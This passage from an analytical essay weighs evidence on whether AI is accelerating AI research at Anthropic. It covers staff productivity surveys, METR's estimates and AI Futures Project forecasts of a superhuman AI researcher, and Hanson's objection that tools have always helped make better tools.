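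The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies did not clearly show that AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required an elevenfold gain over those 16 points.

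The fourfold figure is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which makes them busier without speeding up research as much. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. Research also speeds up less than the staff do, because it needs computation as well as labour.

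The conclusion that AI is below the threshold also depends on the return to research. The threshold is 8% if λ/β is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, and about 19% if it is 0.83. Even the 9% estimate would exceed the lower threshold. The gain per point is also increasing, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

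The newest estimate comes from METR, which spent weeks inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's judgement that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

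These forecasters, from the AI Futures Project, changed their minds quickly. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI for which a company would give up all its human researchers, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November the whole group thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*.

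That is a large change to base on one estimate for one company, especially when the low end of METR's range would mean that AI has little effect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a great deal. Outside the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano has also changed his view. He argued in 2018 that powerful AI would not arrive suddenly, but now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause.

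A speed-up of 1.7 does not show that the loop sustains itself. If it did, the speed-up would keep growing even with computation held fixed. Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing about fourfold a year, so the speed-up could come from a loop that would fade once the company stopped buying chips. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and no leading laboratory publishes those shares.

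### Tools that make better tools

Hanson objects to the whole argument on the grounds that tools have long helped to make better tools without causing a leap in the rate of progress. Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, took over work that programmers once did by hand. The measured trends already include all this help. An estimate of β from past data, for instance, includes what each generation of computers contributed to designing the next. So a feedback loop alone is no reason to expect acceleration, and the same reasoning would have led people to expect sudden accelerations in computing that never happened.

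Chan and colleagues answer that AI could take over a larger share of the work than earlier tools did. By Amdahl's law, automating half of research can at most double its speed, while automating 90% allows up to a tenfold gain and 99% up to a hundredfold one. If tools had taken over half of computer design during the past seventy years, the resulting gain of at most twofold, spread over decades, would have been undetectable among the much larger swings in Nordhaus's data. The history of partial automation is therefore weak evidence of what full automation would do.

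This answer removes an objection but gives no reason to expect a leap. Whether one happens still depends on λ/β and on the computation available for experiments. Hanson can also point out that people have always moved on to the work their tools could not do, so the last few percent may take far longer than the first 26 percent. METR, in its review of Anthropic's February report, raised the opposite possibility, that research could accelerate substantially well before AI does all of it.

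Even if METR's central estimate is right, the acceleration at Anthropic so far is smaller than the acceleration in computing in 1985. Chan and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration possible after full automation, which would be larger than any change between decades since 1945.
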